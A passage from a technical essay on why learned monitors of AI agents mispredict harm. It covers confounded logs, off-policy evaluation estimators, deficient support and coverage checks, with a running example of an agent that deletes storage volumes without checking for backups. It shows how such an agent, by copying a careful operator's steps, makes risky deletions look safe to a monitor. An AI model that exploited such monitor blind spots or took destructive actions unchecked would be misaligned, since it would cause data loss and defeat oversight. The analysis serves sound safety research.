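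P(θ | do(actions), results) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(oᵢ | θ, aᵢ).

Only the results of an action should change the model's beliefs, never the fact that it took the action.

Ortega and colleagues tried both versions on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds in one run, although it won only five times and arm 1 was the best. Choosing an arm multiplies the model's odds that it is the best by six, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best. A round without a payout divides those odds by three, so they still double each time the model loses. When the researchers left out this evidence, the model explored more and settled mostly on the best arm in all three runs.

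A monitor trained on operators' logs can make the same mistake about an agent. Suppose operators detach a volume from its server before deleting it, and check for a backup before each step. At each step, they are 50 times as likely to proceed if the volume has a backup. The agent doesn't check, and 40% of its volumes have a backup. If it proposes the deletion straight away, the predictor infers a 97% chance of a backup and forecasts a loss rate of 3.6%. If it detaches the volume first, the inferred chance rises to 99.9% and the forecast falls to 1.1%. The true loss rate is 54.4% either way. By following the same steps as a careful operator, the agent makes its deletion look safer, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

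One remedy is to keep an expert available during training. The model acts, and at each step the expert says what they would have done. The model learns from the expert's answers, but the history it sees contains its own actions, which reflect no knowledge hidden from it. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues had no comparable method for training from recordings alone and called this an open problem. They stress that the distortion would remain even if the recordings contained every possible sequence, so scarce data is not the cause.

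### When the bias disappears

Facts hidden from a model bias its predictions only if they influenced the choice of action. *Counterfactual World Models* illustrates this with boat examples. The skipper felt the current and could act on it, so a model trained without that information can mistake the current's effects for those of the skipper's action. The autopilot avoids this problem because it chose using only the model's inputs.

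The paper states this contrast as a theorem. Suppose the logging policy picks its action using only information the model also receives, plus random variation unrelated to how each action would turn out. Then, for actions with support, the average outcome the model learns from the log is the average outcome of imposing the action. Coverage is a separate requirement and is easier to check, because inspecting the log can show that an action is missing but can't confirm that the logging policy had no extra information.

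Even a log without confounding gives only an average over hidden conditions. A monitor needs that average before an action, but someone investigating an incident may ask the harder question of whether this particular loss would have happened under a different action. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that logged data alone can't answer this in general. It proposes taking the outcome that occurred and adding the difference between the model's forecasts for the two actions. Across four simulators, this raised the share of variance explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The method works when the action and the hidden disturbance act like separate forces over a short time, and can fail at sudden changes such as collisions. The result of a deletion changes abruptly depending on whether a backup exists, so developers who label past incidents to train a monitor probably can't rely on this method.

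Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, work out how large the bias is. They study agents that coordinate several connected services, such as payment and shipping in an online shop. A shipment may usually follow a payment update in the log, but an agent that changes the payment record itself may not set off a shipment, because a hidden cause was behind both. In a simplified linear model with a single hidden factor, the bias of even the best predictor trained on such a log is

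bias = γ × μ,

where γ is how strongly the hidden factor affects the outcome, and μ is how far the factor's average shifts when someone imposes the action. The extra squared error is at least the square of this bias. The backup example follows the same rule. A missing backup raises the loss rate by 89 percentage points, and the share of volumes without one rises by 58 points when the agent takes over. The product, 0.89 × 0.58, is about 51.6 points, which is the gap between 2.8% and 54.4%. The bias is therefore small if the hidden factor hardly matters, or if the people who chose the actions paid it little attention.

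Song and Cai also prove that the bias can grow, shrink or cancel out as it passes from one service to the next. In their simulations, the squared error of a predictor trained only on observed sequences rose from 0.043 with no hidden influence to 16.309 at the strongest setting, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed at about 0.040. The gap between the two kinds of model widened from 1.259 to 4.764 as they forecast further ahead. It narrowed from 0.254 to 0.132 when an observed variable revealed more about the hidden factor.

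Their results with real language-model agents are harder to interpret. Their method, CausalCompose, identifies changes in one service that repeatedly follow actions in another, builds a map of causes from these patterns, and uses it to predict and guide the agent's actions. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents solved in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and in household tasks described in text.

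| Agent's world model | Shop | Airline | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.10 | 18.19 | 41.79 |
| Trained on observed sequences | 33.33 | 33.33 | 37.31 |
| True causal structure | 52.38 | 23.81 | 42.54 |
| CausalCompose | 54.86 | 39.05 | 49.55 |

CausalCompose did best everywhere, but it beat even a model that had the true causal structure, so removing confounding can't be the whole reason. How the agent received the information also mattered. In one test, highlighting the current goal raised success from 45% to 75% with the same causal map. The method accepts a causal link after a single successful check, and its guarantee covers only the true links it might miss, not the false ones it might add. If a hidden approval step triggers both a payment and a shipment, repeated observation could lead the method to add a false link between them.

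### Does complete logging solve the problem?

Developers have a strong reply to this problem for software agents, because they can record all of an agent's input, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tools. The agent's choice depends only on that input and the random sampling that picks its words, so the agent resembles the autopilot. If it never looked up the backup, its choice can't depend on the backup beyond what the recorded input already explains. If it did look, the log contains what it found. Its private reasoning can stay unrecorded, because that also comes from the input and chance.

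The reply is correct about the agent's own choices, so an agent's logs are better training data than the logs of human operators, who know things that they never type. A predictor trained on the careless agent's own deletions would learn the 54.4% loss rate, but only after those deletions had lost some of the company's customer data.

However, the predictor has to receive everything the agent received. A developer might give it only the last 20 steps to save time and money. If the agent checked for a backup 200 steps earlier and went ahead because it found one, the check is again hidden from the predictor, even though the company has a record of it.

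A human reviewer can also bring hidden information back in, even when the developer has recorded every word of the agent's input. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 deletions, 400 of them for volumes with a backup, and a reviewer must approve each one before it runs. The reviewer looks up the backups, approves all 400 and mistakenly approves 8 of the other 600. The company's log then contains 408 completed deletions, 98% of them with a backup, and a loss rate of about 2.7%. This log is as misleading as the operators' log was. If managers replace the reviewer because the loss rate is low, and use a monitor trained on these records instead, the monitor will forecast a 2.7% chance of loss for proposals that would lose data 54.4% of the time.

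If the developer records the reviewer's approvals, a predictor can correctly forecast what follows an approved deletion. But a monitor that works before the reviewer, or without one, needs forecasts for deletions that nobody has approved, and refused deletions have no outcomes. To adjust for the reviewer's choices, the developer would have to record what the reviewer looked at.

Users can distort the record in two more ways. If a user edits a command before running it and the log keeps the agent's version, the recorded outcome belongs to a different action, which breaks the consistency condition. If a user notices a bad deletion and restores the files within minutes, the log may show no harm. The recorded outcome then includes the effect of the user's repair, as it included the effect of intensive care for the patients with asthma. When an agent works overnight with nobody watching, no user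 is there to make that repair.

Recorded outcomes also depend on who assigns the tasks. If engineers only ask the agent to delete volumes they have already checked, its log will correctly show that their requests are safe. If a new team writes identical requests without checking anything, the forecast will be just as wrong for them as if the agent's choice had been confounded. The choice isn't confounded here, because the agent receives the same text in both cases.

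Unlogged system state, such as the health of the backup service, adds uncertainty to the forecasts but doesn't bias their average if neither the agent nor anyone else responds to it. It becomes a confounder when someone who can see it influences which actions run. For example, if an engineer pauses the agent's deletions whenever the backup service is down, every deletion in the log took place while backups were working, and nothing in the agent's input shows why. A developer who learns about such pauses can start recording them, but can't tell from the log whether other influences of this kind are still missing.

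## What off-policy evaluation can and cannot learn from logs

A company that recommends films or places adverts often wants to know how a new policy would perform before trying it on customers. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from data logged under another policy. Researchers have worked out in detail when logged data is enough for this estimate, and one of their standard methods is a consequence predictor, though they call it something else.

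The methods below assume a log without confounding, so they would all give wrong estimates on the operators' log in the previous section. The examples here use unconfounded logs that lack some of the actions.

### Three ways to estimate harm

The logging policy is π, as before, and the new policy is ν. The log has n records, each with a situation sᵢ, an action aᵢ and the harm hᵢ that followed. Most papers count rewards instead of harms, but the arithmetic is the same.

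The **direct method** trains a model ĥ(s, a) to predict harm, then averages its predictions over the actions the new policy would take:

estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₐ ν(a | sᵢ) × ĥ(sᵢ, a)

The model ĥ is a consequence predictor. A monitor applies the same kind of model to one situation and one action, so it is the direct method without the averaging. Both need accurate predictions for the actions they are used to evaluate. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) points out that developers fit the model without knowing which policy they will later evaluate, so it may be accurate mainly in cases that don't matter for that policy.

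**Inverse propensity scoring** uses no predictor. It reweights the logged outcomes:

estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢ × hᵢ, where wᵢ = ν(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The ratio wᵢ is the importance weight. If the new policy takes an action twice as often as the old one, each record of that action counts double. The method requires accurate propensities, and a propensity above zero for every action the new policy might take.

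The **doubly robust estimator** starts from the direct method and corrects it with the predictor's errors on logged outcomes:

estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ [ Σₐ ν(a | sᵢ) × ĥ(sᵢ, a) + wᵢ × (hᵢ − ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

The doubly robust estimator is right on average if either the predictor or the propensities are right. Dudík and colleagues derive its bias when both are somewhat wrong. Let Δ be the predictor's error, and let δ = 1 − π/π̂ measure the error in the estimated propensity π̂. The direct method's bias is the average of Δ, while the doubly robust estimator's bias is the average of Δ × δ. If the predictor is off by 10 percentage points everywhere and δ is 0.1, the direct method's bias is 10 points and the doubly robust estimator's is one point.

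They tested the three methods on nine public classification datasets, which they turned into logs by picking a label at random and revealing only whether it was correct. The direct method, with a simple linear predictor, had by far the largest bias. The other two were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimates varied less. Picking labels at random gives every action the same propensity, so these logs covered the actions much better than an agent's log would.

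### An action that nobody logged

Suppose a new policy takes action X 20% of the time. X does harm half the time, and the alternative does harm 1% of the time. The policy's true rate of harm is

0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 1% = 10.8%.

If the logging policy took X 10% of the time, a log of 10,000 records would contain about 1,000 uses of X, 500 of them harmful, and 9,000 uses of the alternative, 90 of them harmful. The weights are 0.20/0.10 = 2 for X and 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89 for the alternative. Inverse propensity scoring then gives (500 × 2 + 90 × 0.89)/10,000, which is 10.8%.

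If the logging policy took X once in 1,000 steps, the log would contain about ten uses of X, each with a weight of 200. The estimate would still be right on average, but each harmful use would add two percentage points to it. With three harmful uses instead of the expected five, the estimate would drop to 6.8%.

Now suppose the logging policy never took X. All 10,000 records show the alternative, 100 of them harmful, and each has a weight of 0.8. Inverse propensity scoring gives 80/10,000 = 0.8%. A common variant, called self-normalised, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records and gives 80/8,000 = 1%. The true rate of harm is more than ten times either estimate. The usual margin of error would not expose this error, because it is less than 0.2 percentage points here and shrinks as the log grows.

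The doubly robust estimator has no records of X to correct the predictor with, so its estimate is 0.8% + 0.2 × ĥ(X). A predictor that ignores the action would forecast 1% for X, making the estimate 1%. A predictor that forecast 50%, the true rate for X, would make the estimate exactly right. The log is compatible with any overall rate from 0.8% to 20.8%. The bias formula gives the same result. When the true propensity is zero, δ equals 1 and the predictor's whole error remains.

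### How badly learning can go wrong

Sachdeva and colleagues call this condition deficient support. They measure it by the support divergence, the probability that the new policy takes an action the logging policy never takes in that situation, averaged over situations:

D(ν | π) = average over s of Σ ν(a | s), summed over the actions with π(a | s) = 0

In the example, it is 0.2.

Developers also use off-policy estimates to choose among many candidate policies, by picking the one with the best estimate. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that deficient support can ruin this choice even with unlimited data. For any set of candidates that includes the logging policy, there are rewards for which inverse propensity scoring can select a policy that falls short of the best one by at least

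(highest reward − lowest reward) × largest support divergence among the candidates.

They illustrate the danger with an example in which rewards range from −1 to 0. A good policy has a true average reward of −0.1 and a bad one has −0.7, but the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time. If those actions all earn −1, they contribute −0.6 to its average, and none of that appears in the log. The bad policy's estimate is then also −0.1, so the two policies look equally good.

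Inverse propensity scoring in effect gives every unlogged outcome a value of zero. This makes unlogged actions look as bad as possible if outcomes are scored from 0 to 1 with 1 as best, but perfectly safe if the score measures harm, with zero as best.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies:

- Restrict the actions: the new policy may take only actions that the logging policy sometimes took in the same situation.
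- Fill in the missing rewards, either with the lowest possible value or with a predictor's estimate. The doubly robust estimator already does the latter.
- Restrict the policies: consider only candidates whose support divergence is below a chosen limit κ.

The last option requires an estimate of the support divergence. The paper proves that this divergence and the average importance weight add up to 1 in expectation, so subtracting the average weight from 1 gives an estimate. In the example above, the average weight is 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the share of X.

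The researchers built logs from a set of labelled images and a set of credit-card records, and set every propensity below 0.01 to zero. Restricting the actions did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best one. Filling in a predictor's estimate tended to work better than assuming the worst outcome. The doubly robust estimator and the restriction on policies did well on both datasets. As the share of unsupported actions in the image logs rose from 43% to 81%, the accuracy of the restricted policies fell only from 88.4% to 84.7% (the paper labels these figures error rates but treats higher ones as better). When they weakened the predictor by hiding some of its inputs, every method that relied on it got substantially worse, while restricting the policies worked as well as before.

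That is good evidence for limiting how often a new policy leaves the log's coverage. But a monitor would need a very tight limit, because the hidden harm can be as large as κ times the worst outcome. On the scale used earlier, where permanent data loss counts as 1,000, a limit of 1% still allows an average hidden harm of 10 per step. The experiments also contained no actions that were supported but very rare, because the cut-off at 0.01 removed them. The guarantee for the estimated divergence depends on the smallest remaining propensity, and if that were one in 100,000, the guarantee would be vacuous even with a million records.

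### Borrowing from neighbouring cases

Later methods estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* uses cases on either side of a decision boundary. Suppose an agent deletes volumes that have been idle for more than 90 days and keeps the rest. Volumes idle for 89 and 91 days are probably similar, so comparing their outcomes shows the effect of deletion near the boundary. To extend the result to other volumes, the method assumes that the difference in average outcome between two actions is the same in every situation. Under that assumption, deleting a live database rather than keeping it adds no more harm than deleting an abandoned test volume.

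Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, makes use of earlier situations. An action may be impossible in the current situation but may have looked possible an hour ago, when events could still have gone several ways. DOLCE replaces the usual importance weight with

w = ν̄(a | earlier s) / π̄(a | earlier s),

where the bars mean that each policy's probability is averaged over the current situations that could follow the earlier one. It puts these weights into a doubly robust formula.

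DOLCE assumes there are no hidden influences and needs three other conditions. The logging policy must choose using only the current situation. Every action the new policy might take must have had some chance of being logged, given the earlier situation. Finally, the predictor's error must not depend on the current situation once the earlier situation and the action are fixed, which Tamano calls residual invariance. This last condition allows the predictor to be wrong, as long as it is equally wrong in the cases with and without support.

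In simulations with 1,000 records and five actions, Tamano forced the logging policy to take one particular action in a growing share of cases. DOLCE stayed almost unbiased while the standard estimators got worse. But the simulation favoured DOLCE, because the feature that triggered the forced action was unrelated to the earlier situation. A test on intensive-care records is less informative, because all four methods gave nearly the same answer and nobody knows the true value. They estimated that patients would reach a target blood pressure between 95.3% and 95.4% of the time under a new rule for giving drugs that raise it. Coverage was also fairly good, since the 16,043 records, once weighted, carried as much information as 13,676 equally weighted ones.

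Two of DOLCE's conditions would probably fail for the live database. The database was already live an hour ago, so we find no moment by looking back when the agent might have deleted it. Residual invariance would require a predictor to make the same error about live volumes as about test volumes, but the worry is that it is right about test volumes and badly wrong about live ones.

Actions that the logging policy never takes in any situation are even harder to evaluate. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) distinguishes these new actions from actions that lack support only in some situations, and uses features that the new actions share with logged ones. It says that earlier methods for deficient support can't handle new actions, and *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) also says that existing methods can't evaluate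 them. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the log alone is generally not enough to remove the bias. It proposes trying the unsupported actions a limited number of times, which is reasonable for film recommendations because a bad choice does little harm.

### Why long runs make the weights useless

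So far each record has held a single decision. An agent's task may take 30 steps or more, and the importance weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps:

w(run) = Π ν(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)

Suppose that at each step the logging policy chooses between two options with equal probability, while the new policy picks the first 90% of the time. The weight of a step is the new policy's probability of the chosen option divided by the logging policy's, so it is either 1.8 or 0.2. These weights are moderate, but they multiply over a run. After 30 steps, a run that always takes the first option has a weight of about 46 million, and a run that takes each option 15 times has a weight of about 0.0000002. A few rare runs with very large weights therefore dominate the estimate, and most logs won't contain any of them.

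The average squared weight of a step is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. Over 30 steps this grows to 1.64³⁰, or about 2.8 million, so it takes roughly 2.8 million logged runs to provide as much information as one run of the new policy. Every action here has a propensity of 50%, so the logs cover single steps very well, and the problem comes entirely from the length of the run.

A world model avoids importance weights by simulating the new policy's runs, but its errors compound as the runs get longer. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) describes both this problem and the exponential growth of the weights' variance with run length. If a model has an independent 1% chance of a serious error at each step, it has only about a 74% chance of getting through 30 steps without one.

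### Evaluating language-model agents from logs

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies the simulation approach to agents that work in text. Its system, ADWM, turns each observation, such as a web page, into a list of 64 numbers. Given the history and the agent's latest action, ADWM generates the numbers for the next observation by starting from random noise and removing it in 50 steps. The agent under evaluation receives these numbers in a form it can process and chooses its next action. ADWM and the agent alternate until ADWM predicts that the run is over. Another part of ADWM predicts the reward, and the estimate is an average over at least 32 simulated runs.

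The small world model (7.4 million parameters) trains on 256 to 744 logged runs per environment. The environments cover question answering, science experiments described in text, household tasks and online shopping. The training log never includes runs by the agent under evaluation, though in two of the six tests it includes runs by other versions from the same training series.

For each agent, Liu and colleagues created five versions that take a random action at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of steps. They ran all five in the real environment and compared the resulting ranking with ADWM's, using rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. ADWM averaged 0.82 over the six tests and was the only method with a positive correlation in all of them. The next best method, self-normalised importance weighting, averaged 0.48, and the doubly robust estimator averaged −0.15.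 Run weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and some doubly robust estimates reached about 6 × 10²⁰ for a score that can't exceed 1.

Five versions are few for a ranking. In one household test, the correlation was 0.67 with a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1. The predicted scores themselves were far too high, as two of the tests show:

| Share of random actions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
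| Household tasks, true score | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Household tasks, ADWM | 0.792 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.767 | 0.778 |
| Question answering, true score | 0.165 | 0.151 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| Question answering, ADWM | 0.508 | 0.496 | 0.454 | 0.418 | 0.364 |

An agent that acted at random never completed a household task, yet ADWM predicted a score of 0.778 for it. Training repeats successful runs five times because they are scarce, and the estimate takes the highest reward predicted at any point in a run. Both choices may inflate the score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested rankings, not the accuracy of the scores. A ranking can help a developer choose between two agents, but a monitor with a fixed threshold needs accurate scores.

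The comparison with the older methods is also unclear because propensities are hard to define for text. In one household run, the agent asked to go to a bin where it already stood. The data-collection software didn't have that command on its list, so it substituted "go to cabinet 1". The propensity of the executed action is therefore the total probability of every text the software would have converted to that action, which can't be computed in practice. Liu and colleagues used the probability of the action's standard wording instead. The logging agents also always chose their most likely text, so their true propensities for a given prompt were close to 0 or 1. The weighted methods would have worked poorly on such logs even with short runs.

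ADWM still needs coverage. Liu and colleagues state that they did not test agents that act fully outside the log's support or agents from a different model family. In three of the four environments, the model's list of possible actions contains at most 256 actions, all from the log, so an unlogged action has no entry of its own.

ADWM's formula also biases its simulations towards familiar behaviour. ADWM steers each simulated observation towards futures in which the new agent's actions are likely. The correct formula would divide by the logging policy's probabilities, but these are unknown, so Liu and colleagues leave out the division. They present this as a way to keep simulations close to the log, but they also argue in an appendix that the result is still exact if the model of the log is perfect, which doesn't follow. Suppose the logging policy takes action X 10% of the time and the new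 policy takes it 20% of the time. The shortened formula gives X a weight of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the only other action a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so X makes up 2.7% of cases instead of 20%. ADWM avoids this error because it draws the actions themselves from the new agent, but by the paper's own formula the steering still favours situations in which the new agent would act as the logging policy did.

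### From an average to a single verdict

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's average outcome, so a predictor's errors can cancel out. Suppose action X, which does harm half the time, deletes a volume. Half the volumes have a backup, so deleting them does no harm, but deleting any of the others loses data. A predictor that forecasts a 100% chance of loss for volumes with a backup and 0% for those without still averages 50% for X. The direct method therefore gives the correct 10.8% for the policy, even though the predictor would be wrong about every deletion if used as a monitor.

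The other two estimators don't help a monitor judge a single action. The doubly robust correction adds logged errors to a total, and the action being judged has no outcome yet. Inverse propensity scoring could in principle evaluate a policy that takes one action in one situation, but it could use only records of that exact action in that exact situation. An agent's situation includes error messages, file contents and a long conversation, so it hardly ever occurs twice. A monitor therefore has to rely on similar past cases, and in a learned monitor the predictor determines which cases are similar enough.

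A monitor's task is easier than off-policy evaluation in two ways. First, the monitor only has to place an action on the right side of a threshold. If the true chance of permanent loss is 90% and the predictor puts it at 20%, an estimate of the policy's average harm would be badly off, but the monitor described earlier would still block the deletion, because a score of 200 is well above its limit of 50. Second, the monitor can escalate an action to a person when it has too little evidence, whereas an estimate of a policy's average harm has to include every action the policy takes. To escalate for that reason, the monitor needs some measure of how well the log covers the proposed action.

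## How to check whether a log covers an action

Most methods for checking coverage come from medicine and economics, where the action is a treatment and the situation is whatever researchers recorded about each person. The simplest method is to count how often the log contains the action in situations like the present one, but someone has to decide which situations are alike, and the number of distinct situations grows quickly. Hofstede (2026), in *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively*, imagines a study of a benefits programme that records seven facts about each household, such as income group, age group and type of home, with two to five possible values each. It would take at least 8,640 records to show that every combination occurs both with and without the benefit.

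Researchers often fit a model that predicts the action from the situation, then plot a histogram of the predicted probabilities, called propensities. This requires only situations and actions, not outcomes. If there are two possible actions, tall bars near 0 or 1 mean that in many situations the logging policy nearly always chose the same action.

The histogram describes the log as a whole, so a monitor would still need the propensity of the particular action it is evaluating. *Positivity* (2022) distinguishes two causes of a zero propensity. The gap is deterministic if the action can't occur in that situation, and stochastic if it could occur but is missing from the data by chance. More logging eventually fills a stochastic gap, but never the deterministic one created by the hypothetical company's ban on deleting live data. Tamano notes that real systems often have deterministic gaps because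 of eligibility rules and safety constraints. Logs therefore tend to lack actions that somebody already considered too dangerous.

Many researchers skip these checks. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found that 54 never mentioned positivity and only 20 reported checking for violations.

### Weights and effective sample size

If the log will be used to evaluate a new policy, large importance weights are a quick sign that it covers an action poorly. In the previous section's log of 10,000 records, the old policy took action X with probability 0.001, and the new one takes it with probability 0.2. Each record of X has a weight of 200, while every other record has a weight of about 0.8, so one use of X counts as much as 250 other records.

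*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) summarises the largest importance weights with a number, k̂, that rises as extreme values become more dominant. When k̂ is above 0.5, the paper treats the usual effective sample size as unreliable. But k̂ is calculated only from weights in the log, so an action that was never logged contributes nothing to it.

Effective sample size takes in all the weights and returns the number of equally weighted records that would supposedly be as informative:

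ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With the expected ten uses of X, the example gives

ESS = 10,000² / (10 × 200² + 9,990 × 0.8²) ≈ 246.

Only ten records show X. If none of the 246 records showed harm and a developer mistook them all for records of X, the harm rate would seem to be at most 1.2%. With only ten harmless records of X, the rate could be as high as 26%.

The formula also does not use the outcomes. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) lists the approximations used to derive it. The original definition compares the variance of the weighted estimate with that of an estimate from the new policy's own data, so unlike the usual formula, it depends on what is being estimated. In the example, nearly all the uncertainty about harm comes from X, so the original definition gives an effective sample size of about 60 for the new policy's harm rate. The log has ten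 records for estimating the harm rate of X alone, and may have none for X in a particular situation.

The effective sample size can even rise when the log contains less evidence about X. In a log of 1,000 records with a single use of X, it is about 25. Another log of 1,000 records collected the same way has a 37% chance of containing no use of X. Every weight is then equal, and the effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible value.

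Hofstede proposed a version of the effective sample size that compares the log with a randomised experiment, and tested it in simulations with two groups of people who received different treatments. As the groups became less alike, the effective sample size first fell, as it should. But for one of the two estimators it then rose again, reaching the full number of records once the groups had nothing in common. A high value is therefore only weak evidence that the log covers an action, though a low one is still a good reason for concern. Limited overlap can also substantially distort confidence intervals, as Rothe (2017) showed in *Robust Confidence Intervals for Average Treatment Effects under Limited Overlap*, so they are not a safe substitute.

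### Trimming the log

Another response to poor overlap is to discard the records that suffer from it. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, worked out which records to drop when comparing two actions. If e is the propensity of one of them, the variance of the estimated difference between their effects is proportional to

1 / (e × (1 − e)).

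An action's propensity, e, is the probability that it was taken in a given situation. The variance of an estimate of the action's effect scales with 1/(e(1 − e)). This is 4 when e is 0.5 and about 1,000 when e is 0.001, so the second case needs about 250 times as many records for the same precision. Dropping records with propensities near 0 or 1 can make the overall estimate more precise even though fewer records remain. "Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects" suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping only records with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

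An earlier version of the paper, *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006), applied the method to data on a job-training programme, in which most of the comparison group differed greatly from the trainees. Dropping 2,363 of the 2,675 records reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of about 160,000, but the estimate then gave the effect of training only for people like those in the remaining 312 records.

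In the hypothetical company's log, the propensity of deletion is close to 1 for unused test volumes and 0 for live ones, so the rule would discard both. This is stricter than necessary for a monitor, which needs records of deletions to forecast what a deletion does, but doesn't need records of the alternative. The monitor could therefore keep the test volumes, but it would still have no records of deleting the live database.

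*Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) uses simulation to estimate how much bias a gap in coverage causes. An analyst fits one model of how the logging policy chooses actions and another of the outcomes that follow, then treats both as the truth and generates many artificial logs from them. Because the analyst knows the right answer under these models, the average error of the estimates across the artificial logs measures their bias.

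Hofstede calls the result optimistic, and it can be very optimistic when an action is missing from the log. Suppose X never appears in the log, and the outcome model ignores the action and forecasts a 1% chance of harm every time. So in the artificial world, X causes harm 1% of the time. The self-normalised estimate of 1% is correct there, and the check finds no bias, but the new policy's real harm rate is 10.8%.

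### Describing the covered region

Another weakness of propensity models is that they return a number even for situations unlike any in the log. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) shows this with measurements of two species of iris. MaxBox, an earlier method based on propensities, was used to describe the range of sizes that both species share. The range it returned also included several flowers of a third species that was absent from the data.

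Their own method, OverRule, has three steps:

1. Find a compact region that contains nearly all the recorded situations, by learning rules that separate them from points scattered at random.
2. Fit a propensity model inside that region, and mark the records where every relevant action has a propensity above a chosen minimum.
3. Approximate the marked records with short rules that a person can read, such as "under 30 and female, or married".

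For evaluating a new policy, OverRule checks only the actions that the policy might take, which is close to what a monitor needs.

Oberst and colleagues tested OverRule on a version of the job-training data where they had a good substitute for the true region of overlap. With logistic regression as the propensity model, OverRule wrongly marked 15% of people outside the region as covered, and MaxBox wrongly marked 4%. But MaxBox missed 35% of the people inside the region, compared with 9% for OverRule. A researcher may prefer OverRule's balance, but for a monitor, treating an uncovered action as covered is worse than escalating a covered one.

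They found a more troubling pattern in records of opioid prescriptions after surgery. The rules for the first step mostly excluded features that were rare on their own, rather than combinations of common surgery types that never occurred together. Deleting the live database is a missing combination, like the second kind. After further experiments, they recommended using a region that holds at least 98% of the records to find missing combinations. They did not settle how well the method scales to many variables.

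### More context, less overlap

Recording whether a volume had a backup removed the confounding in the operators' log, but each detail added to a log also makes the logged action easier to predict. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) studied this tradeoff in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. They focused on strict overlap, which requires every propensity to lie between some limit η and 1 − η.

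Suppose an agent takes an action half the time, and the log records a number of independent yes-or-no details. Each detail is present in 55% of situations where the agent acts and 45% of those where it doesn't, so it is only a weak clue. With ten details, every situation's propensity (the probability that the agent acts, given the details) lies between 0.1 and 0.9. With 100 details, only about half of situations have a propensity in that range, and with 1,000 only about 0.2% do, because that many weak clues together nearly determine whether the agent acts.

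D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap puts a fixed limit on how much the situations with and without the action can differ, however many variables there are. As the number of variables grows, the average amount of new information that each provides about the choice must therefore shrink towards zero. They also prove a limit on what trimming can save. If the best possible classifier predicts the action with accuracy A, then

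share of situations with propensity between η and 1 − η ≤ (1 − A) / η.

If someone with the full context could predict an agent's choice 99.9% of the time, an action would have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9 in at most 1% of situations. This limit is a property of the logging policy, so a longer log from the same policy doesn't change it.

If the logging policy's choice depends only on a short summary of the situation, overlap in that summary is enough. D'Amour and colleagues also discuss a weaker requirement that applies when outcomes depend on only a few features. Suppose data loss after a deletion depends only on whether the volume has a backup and whether the provider can undo the deletion. The log then needs deletions for each of the four combinations, not for every conversation that might precede one. But if loss also depends on something the summary leaves out, such as whether the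 backup is damaged, the forecast can still be misleading despite good overlap in the summary.

### When are two commands alike?

A language-model agent hardly ever faces the same situation twice, and it composes its commands freely, so a coverage check has to count similar records instead of identical ones. One way to find similar records is to compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts that the model treats as similar get nearby lists.

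The count then depends on the distance limit the analyst sets. For the proposed deletion of the live database, a strict limit might exclude every record in the log. A looser one might include the twenty deletions of test volumes, and a very loose one might include most of the log's million steps. Hofstede makes the same criticism of a recent method that counts nearby records, because the analyst has to choose how quickly a record's influence decreases with distance.

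Checking whether the new case lies between recorded ones avoids that choice, but *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) notes that this condition is hard to meet even with a moderate number of variables. Embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so even many routine commands would probably fail the check.

Commands with similar wording also don't reliably have similar effects. In the database language SQL, `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7` removes one order, while `DELETE FROM orders` removes them all. With many tools, adding `--dry-run` turns a destructive command into a harmless preview. Conversely, an agent can delete the same volume with either a one-line command or a long script. The same command's effect can also change over time, as when Railway made the command that had deleted PocketOS's data reversible.

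An embedding trained on the log may make this problem worse. The twenty test deletions can't show that backups matter, so training on them doesn't push the model to separate volumes with a backup from those without. The coverage check could then find twenty close matches for deleting the live database and approve the forecast in a case where the predictor is most likely to be wrong. An embedding from a general language model may do better, because the model's training text probably contains many warnings about production databases. A developer can also have the monitor look up important facts, such as the environment, the backup and the undo window, and count only records that match on all of them. This is more reliable, but it covers only the facts the developer thought of.

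### Using a coverage check to escalate

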